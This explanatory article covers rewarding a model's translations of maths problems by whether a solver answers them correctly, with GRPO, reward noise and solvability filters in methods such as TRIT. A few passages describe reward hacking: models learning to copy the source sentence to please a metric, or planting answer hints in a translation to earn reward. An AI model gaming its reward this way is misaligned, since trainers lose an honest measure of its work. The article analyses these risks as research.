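# Rewarding an intermediate skill by downstream task success: reward noise and the filtering of training questions

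## How an intermediate output can be rewarded by a later result

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. Some skills are hard to score directly. For example, no short program can decide whether a French translation of a maths problem poses the same problem as the English original. Researchers have therefore tried scoring translations indirectly. They give the translated problem to a model to solve, and reward the translator when the model's answer matches the known one. Others score image captions, critiques of draft answers and single steps of reasoning in much the same way.

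The translation in this arrangement is an upstream output, the intermediate product that training should improve. Solving the problem is the downstream task, and the model that attempts it is the solver, which may be the same model that wrote the translation. The trainers want a faithful translation, one that keeps everything needed to pose the same problem, but they measure whether the solver got the answer right. The score is therefore a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality they want.

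Suppose a translator model is given this English question: "In parallelogram ABCD, angle A measures 70 degrees. How large is angle B?" Neighbouring angles of a parallelogram add up to 180 degrees, so the answer is 110. The translator writes several French versions. One begins "Dans le parallélogramme ABCD", and another begins "Dans le quadrilatère ABCD", which could mean any four-sided figure. The solver works out an answer from the French text alone. A program compares that answer with 110, and the result becomes the translator's reward.

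*R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs this loop with one model in both roles. The method trains models to understand questions and reason in languages other than English. For each English problem, the model writes four translations into the target language, then attempts each translation six times, reasoning in English. A translation earns a reward of 1 if at least one of the six attempts is correct and 0 if all six fail.

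### Why answers are easy to check and translations are not

The dependable part of this loop comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the term. Earlier methods scored each response with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a correct response and nothing otherwise. *Tulu 3* used about 15,000 maths problems with known answers, for which the function only had to extract the final answer and compare it with the reference.

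Rewarding a model's reasoning by the correctness of its final answer works well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) required a model to put this answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could check it. The reward depended only on the answer's correctness and the response's format, and didn't otherwise restrict how the model reasoned. The model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

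Answer checkers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that nearly every answer rule-based maths checkers accept is right, but that they reject on average 7 to 14% of correct answers. For example, a program that compares strings may not recognise "0.5" and "1/2" as the same number. A better program can fix most of these errors, because there is a correct number to compare the answer with.

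An English sentence can have many equally good French translations, so a rule that required a match with a reference would reject most of them. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) makes this point and instead uses scores from other models: XCOMET, an automatic metric that correlates well with human ratings, and a general language model acting as a judge.

Scores of that kind can miss the details a maths problem depends on. Liu and colleagues show a Korean translation that turned "parallelogram" into "quadrilateral". COMET, another automatic metric, scored it 0.872, higher than the 0.831 it gave the precise translation. Changing that one word has little effect on general resemblance, but it makes the angle question above impossible to answer, because angle B of an arbitrary quadrilateral could be almost anything.

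Training against such a metric also tends to make its errors more common, since the model drifts towards whatever the metric overrates. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, give the example of an English sentence to be translated into Chinese. The metric MetricX, which runs from −25 (worst) to 0 (best), gave −2.36 to a version in Korean and −3.08 to a paraphrase still in English. When they used metrics like this as the reward, models in some language directions learned to simply repeat the source sentence.

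Rewarding task success can catch the parallelogram problem, but it doesn't prevent copying. If the translator copies the English question word for word, the solver can still answer it, and the translator would get full reward. R3S therefore checks the language and format of each translation before the solver sees it, and gives a reward of 0 to any that fails.

### From rewards to updates

A row of zeros and ones does not yet train anything; an algorithm has to convert it into changes in the model's probabilities. R3S uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which DeepSeek-R1 later made popular. The model samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt, and each output i receives a reward rᵢ. GRPO then computes an advantage for each output:

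Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here "std" is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group mean replaces the second network that PPO, an older method, trains alongside the model to estimate the expected reward.

Suppose four French translations of one question earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.75, so three translations lie 0.25 above it and one lies 0.75 below. The squared deviations average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing each deviation by 0.433 gives advantages of +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 and +0.58. *SEVA* (2026), a paper on training fact-checking models, divides the summed squares by G − 1 instead of G, which makes the standard deviation 0.5 and the advantages +0.5 and −1.5.

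Under either convention, the lone zero gets a push three times as strong as any of the ones. More generally, if k of G outputs earn a 1 and the rest a 0, and the standard deviation is computed by dividing by G as in the first calculation, each success has an advantage of +√((G − k)/k) and each failure −√(k/(G − k)). The rarer result always gets the bigger push, which is sensible when that result is informative. But if the third translation was faithful and the solver made a mistake, GRPO pushes the model away from a good translation harder than it pushes it towards any of the others.

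If all four translations earn a 1, the mean is 1 and both the deviations and the standard deviation are 0, so the advantage becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, follows standard practice and sets the advantage to zero in this case. Other implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which also gives zero. The same happens when all four translations earn a 0. In both cases, no output becomes more or less likely because of its reward, and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the usual monitoring does not reveal the problem, because loss and accuracy curves can look stable after the updates have stopped having any effect.

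In translation training, a question that the solver can never solve therefore does little direct harm. Every translation of it scores 0, so the rewards are equal and only computing time is wasted. Questions that the solver occasionally gets right do more harm, because equally faithful translations can score 1 or 0 by chance, and GRPO updates the model based on those differences.

### Four outcomes

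A translation is either faithful or damaged, and the solver either reaches the right answer or does not.

| | Solver succeeds: reward 1 | Solver fails: reward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful translation** | Deserved reward | False negative (wrong penalty) |
| **Damaged translation** | False positive (wrong reward) | Deserved zero |

A false negative is a good upstream output that receives zero reward. In the running example, the French text keeps "parallélogramme", but the solver still gets the angle wrong. Perhaps it made an arithmetic error, does not know the geometry, or reads French badly. The zero reward penalizes the translation if any other translation in the group succeeds, because GRPO then gives it a negative advantage.

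A false positive is a bad upstream output that earns a reward anyway. The text says only "quadrilatère", so the question has no definite answer. But a solver trained on thousands of textbook exercises may well assume that the figure is a parallelogram and answer 110. The R3S rule makes false positives somewhat more likely, since one lucky attempt in six is enough to earn the reward. But it also reduces the opposite error, in which a faithful translation goes unrewarded because of an occasional solver mistake.

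Which cell an output belongs in depends on what the trainers want. Gupta and Joshi point out that in ordinary maths training, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning, but not if the aim is only a correct answer. The aim in training a translator is faithful translation, so a right answer to a question that the translation damaged counts as an error, even though the answer checker marked the answer correctly.

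The two error rates combine into one number. Let ρ⁻ be the share of good outputs that get zero reward and ρ⁺ the share of bad outputs that get a reward. Good outputs then earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and bad ones earn ρ⁺, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

The reward is a perfect proxy for quality at J = 1 and carries no information about it at J = 0, where good and bad outputs receive the same reward on average. An unsolvable question has J = 0 because all translations fail, whether faithful or damaged.

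J describes errors that occur at random. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow training down, while wrong rewards that the model can learn to trigger may stall it or make it collapse. A solver's mistakes seem random, at least among translations of the same question. But a model could learn to trigger wrong rewards by copying the English or by working a hint about the answer into the French text. A low rate of false positives at the start of training is therefore only partly reassuring.

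### The solvability filter

If many wrong penalties come from questions that are too hard for the solver, one remedy is to leave those questions out. A solvability filter admits a question to training only if the solver's pass rate on the original question, meaning the share of its sampled attempts that are correct, reaches a threshold θ. Liu and colleagues write the admitted set as

Q_stable = {q ∈ Q_en : AvgAcc(q) ≥ θ}

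where Q_en is a batch of English questions and AvgAcc(q) is the average accuracy of the solver's attempts at question q. The attempts are at the English original, so no translation error can affect the result. With six attempts and a threshold of 1/3, a question needs two correct answers to get in. If the solver usually succeeds on the English text and then fails six times out of six on the French, the French becomes the main suspect.

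A zero reward can be mostly noise on a hard question, yet usually indicate a damaged translation on an easier one. Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a faithful translation succeeds, and treat the attempts as independent. All six fail with probability (1 − p)⁶, which is 53% when p is 0.1 and under 2% when p is 0.5. Suppose also that four translations in five are faithful and that damaged ones always fail. Then about two-thirds of all zeros fall on faithful translations when p is 0.1, compared with about 6% when p is 0.5.

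The filter also makes mistakes, because it relies on only a few attempts per question. Under the same assumptions, and if the English original is as hard as its faithful translation, a question with p = 0.1 still produces two or more correct answers out of six about 11% of the time, which is enough to pass a threshold of 1/3. A question with p = 0.5 falls below the threshold about as often and is wrongly dropped from training. More attempts per question would reduce both mistakes but require more computing.

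If the threshold θ is low, training includes questions that the solver mostly fails, and these lead to wrong penalties. Raising θ removes many of them, but it also reduces coverage, which is the number of questions left to train on, and diversity, which is how varied those questions are in subject, form and difficulty. Hard questions are the first to be removed, and if they are also the ones with long chains of conditions and unusual terms, the translator loses the practice it most needs.

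## Experiments on whether task success tracks translation quality

Filtering out hard questions helps only if the solver's success on the remaining questions depends on how faithful the translation is. Researchers have tested for this dependence by comparing solver accuracy with separate judgements of translation quality, in mathematics and other tasks.

### The parallelogram problem

The Korean translation that turned "parallelogram" into "quadrilateral" is of a coordinate geometry problem. Three vertices of a parallelogram are (5, 3), (6, 8) and (7, 4), the fourth is (x, y), and x is greater than 7. The task is to find x + y.

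In a parallelogram, each pair of opposite vertices has the same coordinate sum. The fourth vertex is therefore (4, 7) if it lies opposite (7, 4), (6, −1) if it lies opposite (6, 8), and (8, 9) if it lies opposite (5, 3). Only (8, 9) has x above 7, so the answer, the sum of its coordinates, is 17. If the figure can be any quadrilateral, (10, 3) and (10, 10) are both valid fourth vertices, with sums of 13 and 20. The Korean version, which COMET scored above the precise one, therefore has no definite answer.

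A solver could still answer 17 by guessing that the quadrilateral is a parallelogram. The condition that x exceeds 7 is a clue, because it would be odd for an arbitrary quadrilateral but is useful for choosing between three parallelograms. The solver may also have seen the original problem in training. R3S requires only one correct answer in six attempts. Even if the solver assumes a parallelogram in only one attempt out of five, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. So task success can catch an error that COMET misses, but it won't necessarily do so.

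### Translations of the same question

To test how often task success tracks translation quality, Liu and colleagues generated several translations of each problem in MATH500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. They measured how often a solver, reasoning in English, answered each translation correctly, and selected pairs of translations with different accuracies. They then used another model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to judge which translation in each pair was more faithful to the English. They repeated each comparison several times with the order swapped, because a candidate's position tends to affect a model's judgement.

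| Pairs compared | Higher-accuracy translation judged better | Judged worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracies differ by more than 0.2 | 64.3% | 30.4% | 5.3% |
| One accuracy is zero, the other is not | 75.9% | 16.1% | 8.0% |

If accuracy were unrelated to quality, "better" and "worse" would be about equally common. Excluding ties, the translation with the higher accuracy was rated better in about 68% of the first kind of pair and 82% of the second, so accuracy is a real but noisy signal of quality.

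Luck probably explains part of the difference between the rows. Suppose the solver attempts two equally faithful translations six times each, as in R3S training, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt. Their measured accuracies will differ by more than 0.2 in 39% of such pairs, but exactly one translation will score zero in only 3%. On a harder question, where each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that exactly one scores zero rises to 50%. A solvability filter would remove most questions this hard.

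The judge also makes mistakes, so some of the 16.1% may be cases where the solver was right about the translation and the judge was wrong. Liu and colleagues claim only that accuracy reflects whether a translation keeps the information needed to solve the problem.

They tested COMET separately, with GPT-5 as the judge. COMET's ranking matched GPT-5's on 59% of 200 pairs of translations from FLORES-200, a benchmark of general text, but on only 46% of 200 pairs of translated maths problems. If every pair has a winner, random choice would match 50% of the time, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for 200 pairs, so COMET did no better than chance on maths.

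This 46% can't be compared directly with the 75.9%, because the two tests used different problems and different judges, and the MATH500 test included only pairs on which the solver's results differed. A fair comparison of the solver and COMET would score the same pairs with both.

### Differences between problems and languages

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, studied translation in the opposite direction. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, translate problems into English and then solve them, repeating the process 100 times. The problems came from MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in eleven languages. For each non-English problem, they compared the model's accuracy with its average score on ChrF++, a metric that counts the short strings of characters and words a translation shares with a reference. The correlation was 0.583, so differences in ChrF++ account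 for about a third of the variance in accuracy.

The experiment included only problems that the model solved more than 90% of the time in English. If the model solves a problem only 20% of the time in English, even a perfect translation would leave its accuracy at about 20%, giving a data point with high translation quality and low accuracy. Enough of these points would hide the effect of translation quality. Because harder problems were excluded, the 0.583 figure applies only to easy ones.

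Another weakness of the figure is that it pools languages. Before any training, the model solved 78.0% of the Spanish problems and 13.2% of the Swahili ones. Huang and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the model's translations out of 100, and the averages were 87.3 for Spanish and 7.7 for Swahili. Differences this large between languages would produce a correlation even if better translations made no difference within either language. GRPO compares translations of a single question into a single language, so the MATH500 test, which also compares translations of the same question, is closer to the comparison made in training.

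A substitution experiment in the same work gives better evidence of cause and effect. Huang and colleagues replaced the model's own translations with Gemini's, or with the reference English, and had the model solve the problems from those. The model solved them much more accurately, so better translations cause more correct answers, at least when the improvement is large.

The effect of ordinary translation errors is smaller. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied five English benchmarks that DeepL had translated into other European languages. Language models marked the translation errors, and a regression estimated how much these errors lowered accuracy, controlling for whether a model had solved the English original and for faults in the English text. Errors were associated with a drop in accuracy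 of about 6 to 8 percentage points, or 6 to 11 among items that could be solved in English.

Some translation errors clearly caused a model to fail questions it had solved in English. A Danish science question asked about stopping time instead of stopping distance, and a Slovenian maths problem changed feet to metres, which spoiled the calculation.

For a reward based on one attempt, this drop corresponds to J, the gap between the average reward of good and bad outputs. A J of about 0.1 is small. If a model answers 80% of clean items correctly and 70% of those with an error, a wrong answer is only 1.5 times as likely after an error as without one. The range is slightly wider among items solvable in English, which is consistent with filtering raising J.

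These numbers probably underestimate the effect of a serious error. Many marked errors are minor, and several of the benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model can pick the right option without understanding every word. The marking was also unreliable. Even the best annotator, GPT-5.2, reached only 0.55 on a scale where 1 means full agreement with professional translators about where the errors were. Mislabelled items make the measured difference between clean and damaged translations smaller than the real one.

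### Other tasks

Researchers judged translations by success on a later task before they used that success as a reward. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues, 2022) compared nine translation metrics with success in three tasks: turning questions about flights into database queries, answering questions about a passage, and tracking what a customer wants in a conversation. In one example, a Chinese speaker's request for good Jamaican food in Cambridge becomes an English question about whether Cambridge has a good meal in Jamaica, which would lead a system to look for restaurants in the wrong country.

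Moghe and colleagues applied a single-attempt solvability filter, keeping only items that the task system got right in English, so that a later failure would point to the translation. They then chose a cut-off for each metric and checked whether translations below it were the ones that failed. No metric's correlation with task failure exceeded 0.262 on any task, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation, and they count anything under 0.3 as negligible. For example, one translated flight request had lost the words "United Airlines", yet it scored 0.51 on a version of COMET. A correct translation about flying from Miami to Cleveland scored −0.1 on the same metric, below the cut-off of −0.028.

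A low correlation could be due to a flaw in either the metric or the task, so the researchers inspected samples by hand. Among translations that COMET rejected but the task system handled correctly, between 49% and 73% contained no error, depending on the task. COMET was wrong to reject these translations, which often just used different words from the reference. The rest contained errors, but the task system succeeded anyway.

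The inspection also revealed a problem for solvability filters. The task system itself caused 25% of the errors examined in the database task, 20% in question answering and 5% in conversation tracking. In one case, the system passed the filter with the reference wording, "nonstop" flights, but failed when the translation said "direct" flights. A filter that tests only the English original can't rule out such failures, so the reward will still wrongly penalize some translations.

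### Question answering as a translation metric

A maths problem provides only one question for testing its translation. Other researchers have written several questions about each text to check more of its content.

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) presents a method for English speakers who need to know whether a translation is safe to use but can't read it. A language model lists facts stated in the English source and writes questions about them, a little over three per sentence on average. It answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the translation after Google Translate has turned it back into English. The score is the average similarity between the two sets of answers. Back-translating avoids having the model answer directly from the foreign text, which models do less reliably and where their mistakes would look like translation errors. However, a bad back-translation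 can make a good translation look faulty.

When Ki and colleagues planted errors in translations of COVID-19 information, the word overlap between answers averaged 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for changes of meaning. The gap was much smaller on real biomedical translations, where overlap averaged 0.736 for the mildest category and 0.688 for critical errors. In a simulation of the decision to accept or reject a translation, word overlap matched the decision implied by professional annotations in 75.75% of cases, against 68.85% for the best competing metric. The results depended considerably on how the answers were compared, since another method correlated best with human ratings, though only at 0.265, but matched just 63.77% of the decisions.

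For longer texts the advantage is less clear. Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, used reading-comprehension questions to choose between translations of literary paragraphs. Their method, TREQA, agreed with the experts' preference in 65.0% of 180 comparisons and COMET in 62.2%, a difference of about five comparisons. On a second collection of novels, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to list the translation errors beat every version of TREQA in all three language pairs.

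Their failure cases resemble those of a maths solver. Sometimes no question covered the error, so a bad translation went undetected. In other cases, the answering model gave a wrong or unsupported answer. Letting the question writer see the competing translations usually helped, because it could ask about the points on which they differed. This is not possible with a maths problem, because its question is fixed before translation.

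*OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) used people instead of a model to answer the questions. English speakers recorded requests about health and everyday matters, four speech translation systems translated them into Portuguese, and Portuguese speakers answered up to ten questions about each translation. The English speakers then rated how usable each translation was. Over 1,738 exchanges, the share of questions answered correctly predicted these ratings substantially better than standard metrics did. However, the English speakers saw the question results before giving their final ratings, so some of the relationship was a product of the study's design.

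### Errors that task success does not reveal

A task can reveal an error only if the error changes the result. Huang and colleagues give an example from a model they trained in Swahili with rewards for correct answers. The problem says that a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and asks for the total. The model misread this as two cages for birds and half as much space for pet birds. Its answer of 3 was still correct, because two plus half of two is three whatever the objects are.

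The same kind of translation error can affect the reward in one problem and not in another. Changing feet to metres ruined the Slovenian calculation, but the same change in a problem about the area of a 3 by 4 rectangle would get past an answer checker that compares only numbers, because the area is 12 in either unit. If a problem mentions a price that the solution never uses, a translator could get the price wrong or leave it out without affecting the reward.

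Task success doesn't reflect tone, for a similar reason. A French problem has the same solution whether it addresses the pupil as "tu" or "vous". In the conversations that Moghe and colleagues studied, translations often dropped pleasantries such as "please", and the system still identified what the customer wanted. Those omissions could matter more in a conversation with a person.

Clumsy grammar did little harm in the database and conversation tasks, but in question answering it led to wrong answers when it affected the question itself. Writing more questions doesn't ensure that translation errors are caught. AskQE was weak at detecting misspellings, changes of intensity such as "small" to "very small", and added details that the context already implied.

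In training, a clumsy or careless translation is as likely to earn the reward as a good one if the two differ only in these respects.

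## TRIT: rewarding a translation when the translated problem can be solved

R3S is a redesign of TRIT (Translation-Reasoning Integrated Training), which Liu and colleagues at Nanjing University and partner institutions released in February 2026. TRIT has the model do all its reasoning in the target language, whereas R3S has it solve each translated problem in English.

Reasoning models often switch to English when they get a question in another language, and they tend to do better that way. On *MMATH* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of competition problems in ten languages, one 32-billion-parameter model averaged 57% when it reasoned in a different language from the question's and 33% when it reasoned in the question's own, though not on the same problems. But a Korean pupil who asks for help in Korean may not be able to follow a solution in English. TRIT is meant to make reasoning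 in the target language more accurate. A model can get a Korean question wrong because it misreads the question or because it reasons badly in Korean, and translation training addresses the misreading.

### The training loop

With Korean as the target language, TRIT handles each English question as follows:

1. The model reads the English question and answers it six times in Korean. If the average reward of these attempts reaches the threshold θ, the question goes on to the next step.
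2. The model writes four Korean translations of the question.
3. The model attempts each valid translation six times, again reasoning in Korean.
4. Each translation earns 1 or 0 by the same rule as in R3S, under which one correct attempt is enough.

The first step keeps only questions the model can solve while writing out its reasoning in Korean, which is a stricter test than solving them in English. This makes weak Korean reasoning a less likely reason for a translation to fail.

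Suppose the model gets the parallelogram problem from the previous section and passes the filter. Two of its translations are precise, and the model solves one in four of six attempts and the other in three. A third translation has "quadrilateral" instead of "parallelogram", and the model gets the correct answer, 17, once by assuming the shape is a parallelogram. The fourth leaves out the condition that x exceeds 7, and all six attempts fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO pushes the model away from the fourth translation, but it pushes equally towards the other three, because a translation earns the same reward whether the model solves it once or four times.

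The reasoning attempts have their own reward, which depends on whether the answer is correct and whether the response passes three checks. The response must follow the required format, stay in the target language and avoid degenerate repetition. A correct response that passes every check earns 1, an incorrect one that passes them earns 0.1, and a response that fails any check earns 0. When the target language is Korean, a correct answer reasoned in English therefore earns less than an incorrect Korean response that passes the checks. The repetition check is needed because a model can reach the right answer through unreadable text. Liu and colleagues show a Japanese solution that reaches the correct result but contains long stretches of only the word "です" (roughly "is").

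The 0.1 reward for wrong answers that pass the checks means the model can learn to keep to Korean even from questions it can't solve. If all six attempts at a question are wrong but four pass the checks, the rewards are four values of 0.1 and two of 0. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.71 and −1.41, the same as if the four had earned 1.

Liu and colleagues set the filter's threshold θ at 1/3 by default. One correct attempt and five valid but wrong ones average 0.25, so a question needs at least two correct attempts to pass.

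The loop produces three kinds of training data, and GRPO uses all of them to update the same model:

| Training data | The model reads | The model writes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-lingual reasoning | English question | Solution in the target language | 1, 0.1 or 0 |
| Translation | English question | Question in the target language | 1 or 0 |
| Target-language reasoning | Its own translation | Solution in the target language | 1, 0.1 or 0 |

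Testing translations this way takes a lot of computing. A question that passes the filter can require 34 outputs: six first attempts, four translations and 24 attempts at those translations. Thirty of these are full solutions of up to 8,192 tokens (word fragments). But the solutions also serve as reasoning practice, so the translation reward accounts for only part of this computing.

### Models, languages and questions

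Liu and colleagues trained three small models: DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The target languages were French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. For each language they used 3,000 English questions and no ready-made translations.

The training questions were deliberately chosen to be hard. Of each 3,000 questions, there were 2,000 that the untrained model solved less than half the time and 1,000 that it never solved. That unsolved third had little chance of passing the filter at first, and could become useful for translation only as the model got better at solving those questions.

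The questions came from a collection built for *DAPO* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Every answer in the collection is an integer. Where the original answer was an expression such as (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c. Integer answers are easy to check and harder to guess than multiple-choice answers, so fewer damaged translations should earn a reward.

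### Results on MMATH

Liu and colleagues mainly compared TRIT with reinforcement learning that uses a soft language reward, a method from Mistral's *Magistral* (2025). Mistral gave a response up to 1 point for format and correctness, and another 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. Liu and colleagues also trained models on external translations, written beforehand by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The scores below are language-consistent accuracy on MMATH, averaged over the five languages. This is the share of responses that are correct and reasoned in the language of the question.

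| Model | Soft language reward | TRIT | Gain over soft reward | Gain over external translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24.1% | 33.5% | 9.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.7% | 44.5% | 7.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | 60.2% | 4.6 points | 1.4 points |

Much of the 9.4-point gain comes from Korean. With the soft reward, the smallest model solved 38.9% of the Korean problems but never while reasoning in Korean, so it scored 0.0%. A correct answer earned 1 in English and 1.1 in Korean, so switching to Korean increased the reward only if accuracy fell by less than about ten percentage points. This can't fully explain the score, because the same model learned to reason in Thai despite a similar loss of accuracy. If it had scored 23.6% in Korean, as a rival method called M-Thinker did, its average would have been 28.9% and TRIT's lead about half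 as large.

With the soft reward, the two Qwen3 models already reasoned in the right language almost every time, so TRIT's gains of 7.8 and 4.6 points came from more correct answers.

*Think Natively* (2025) introduced M-Thinker, which rewards a model when its reasoning in the target language matches its reasoning in English, as judged by an external model. TRIT beat M-Thinker by about 5 points on the Qwen3 models, according to *TRIT*, NJUNLP's public code page for the project. Liu and colleagues found that a likely reason is that Qwen3-1.7B already scored 0.930 out of 1 for agreement between the two sets of reasoning before any training. Nearly every response would have earned a similar reward, which leaves GRPO little to compare. M-Thinker training lowered the score to 0.923, while TRIT, which never rewards this agreement, raised it to 0.947.

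The gains over external translations are much less certain. MMATH contains 374 problems, of which 311 come from the fairly easy MATH-500 set. The final score weights four groups of problems equally, so the 63 hardest problems account for three-quarters of it. The smallest group has 15 problems from the 2025 AIME competition, or 75 across five languages. Solving three more of those 75 would raise a model's average by one point, which is more than TRIT's lead over external translations on the smallest model. All three differences favour TRIT, which is some evidence of a real advantage, but any one of them could be luck. The comparison does show that a small model trained on its own translations can do at least about as well as one trained on a far stronger translator's.

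The language half of the score is also in some doubt. TRIT kept to the right language more than 99% of the time, according to an automatic detector that classifies each response as a whole. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, a later paper that shares several authors with TRIT, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models can pass such detectors with mixed-language text. They checked each line of reasoning separately. When they retrained M-Thinker on a 4-billion-parameter base model, it solved 36.5% of MMATH's French problems, but only 10.1% with at least nine-tenths of the steps in French. TRIT's reasoning may therefore be less purely French or Korean than the 99% figure suggests. The detector's weakness also affects the scores of the methods TRIT was compared with, so it's less clear how a stricter check would change the gaps between them.

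### Whether the translations improved

A higher maths score doesn't prove that the model translates better, since two-thirds of the kinds of data in the loop train it to reason. Liu and colleagues therefore had a judge compare TRIT's translations with the baseline's on MATH500. The judge preferred TRIT's up to 3.3 times as often as the baseline's, or in up to 77% of comparisons excluding ties.

They also tested the models on FLORES-200, the benchmark of general text. COMET scores rose by 8.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.2 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for Qwen3-4B. COMET was no better than chance at ranking translated maths problems, but it was designed for general text. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) found that when one translation system led another by 0.56 points on the 2022 version of COMET, human raters preferred the same system about 80% of the time. Even the smallest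 gain here is well above 0.56 points, though the comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues don't specify which version of COMET they used.

These results matter because the same model translates the problem and solves it. The reward could in principle favour translations that hint at the answer or use strange wording that only this model understands. Neither would be likely to raise an outside judge's scores, and neither would help on FLORES-200, where there is no problem to solve. If training encouraged either, the effect was too small to cancel the improvement.

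However, the gains can't all be credited to the translation reward, because writing thousands of solutions in Thai gives a model practice in the language, which alone may improve its translations. The smallest model started with the weakest command of the target languages, so such practice could explain a good part of its 8.4-point gain.

### Removing translation training

To isolate the effect of translation training, Liu and colleagues left the translation data out of the updates to Qwen3-1.7B. The model still wrote and tested translations and practised solving the translated problems, but the translation rewards no longer changed how it translated. Its score on MMATH fell from 44.5% to 41.8%.

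Rewarding translations by task success added 2.7 points, even though some of those rewards were wrong. Most of TRIT's advantage came from the rest of the loop, including the stricter reasoning reward and the practice on English questions. Without the translation reward, the model still beat the one trained with the soft language reward by 5.1 points, about two-thirds of the full 7.8-point gain.

The model trained on the external translations scored 42.7%, compared with 41.8% for the model that used its own translations without learning from their rewards. Better-translated questions may therefore account for about one point of the 2.7-point gain. The model that learned to translate scored 44.5%. If its lead over the model trained on the stronger translator's questions is real, translation training does more than supply cleaner questions. It may also teach the model to understand questions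 in the target language.

Two other measurements support this. Liu and colleagues found that TRIT made the model's internal representations of English questions and their translations more alike, with similarity rising by 15.9 percentage points in the final layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When they let Qwen3-1.7B reason in any language, TRIT reached 52.1%, 4.1 points above the soft-reward method, so its benefit isn't limited to making the model comply with a language rule.

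The ablation gives only limited evidence about how good the reward is. It compares an imperfect translation reward with no translation reward, and an imperfect reward can do better than none while still penalising many faithful translations. Measuring how much those mistakes reduce accuracy would require another run in which a reliable judge scored the same translations and nothing else changed.

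## How TRIT's threshold trades wrong penalties against lost questions

Changing the filter's threshold is a rougher way to measure the harm those mistakes do. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B at several thresholds and compared the wrong penalties and final accuracy at each one.

### How often a faithful translation scores zero

If the solver answers a faithful translation correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the false-negative rate is the chance that all six fail:

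ρ⁻(p) = (1 − p)⁶

For a question that the solver gets right half the time, the rate is 1/64, or 1.6%. It rises to 8.8% if the solver is right a third of the time, and to 33.5% if it is right a sixth of the time.

With one attempt per translation, the rate of wrong penalties at p = 1/2 would be 50%. Requiring only one success in six attempts therefore prevents nearly all wrong penalties on questions of medium difficulty, but it helps less with hard questions. At p = 1/6, going from one attempt to six lowers the rate only from 83% to 33.5%.

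These figures are probably too optimistic, because real attempts are not independent. Suppose the solver always understands half of the faithful Korean translations of a question and always misreads a term in the other half. Its average success rate is 1/2, but half of the faithful translations score zero, instead of the 1.6% expected if attempts were independent. Extra attempts protect a translation against occasional slips, but not against a mistake the solver makes every time.

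### Which questions each threshold admits

With six attempts at each English question, thresholds of 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 require at least one, two, three and four correct answers. The 0.1 rewards for valid wrong answers are never enough to replace a missing correct answer. For example, three correct answers and three valid wrong ones give an average reward of 0.55, which is below the 2/3 threshold.

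The chance that a question passes depends on p as follows, again assuming independent attempts:

| Threshold θ | Correct answers needed | Passes if p = 1/6 | Passes if p = 1/3 | Passes if p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1 of 6 | 67% | 91% | 98% |
| 1/3 | 2 of 6 | 26% | 65% | 89% |
| 1/2 | 3 of 6 | 6% | 32% | 66% |
| 2/3 | 4 of 6 | 1% | 10% | 34% |

A question with p = 1/6 should fail a threshold of 1/3, but about a quarter of the time the solver happens to answer it correctly twice and it passes. The solver then makes fresh attempts at the translations with no better chance of success than before, so a third of the faithful translations of such a question will still score zero.

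These lucky entries can cause most of the remaining errors. In a pool where half the questions have p = 1/6 and half have p = 1/2, 17.5% of faithful translations score zero without a filter. A threshold of θ = 1/3 keeps 58% of the questions and halves the error rate to 8.8%. The harder questions make up less than a quarter of those kept but account for 86% of the wrong penalties. Raising θ to 2/3 removes nearly all the harder questions and lowers the error rate to 2.4%, but keeps only 18% of all questions.

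Most of the questions lost in that last step would rarely have led to wrong penalties. A threshold of 2/3 rejects about two-thirds of the questions with p = 1/2, even though only 1.6% of faithful translations are wrongly penalised at that value of p.

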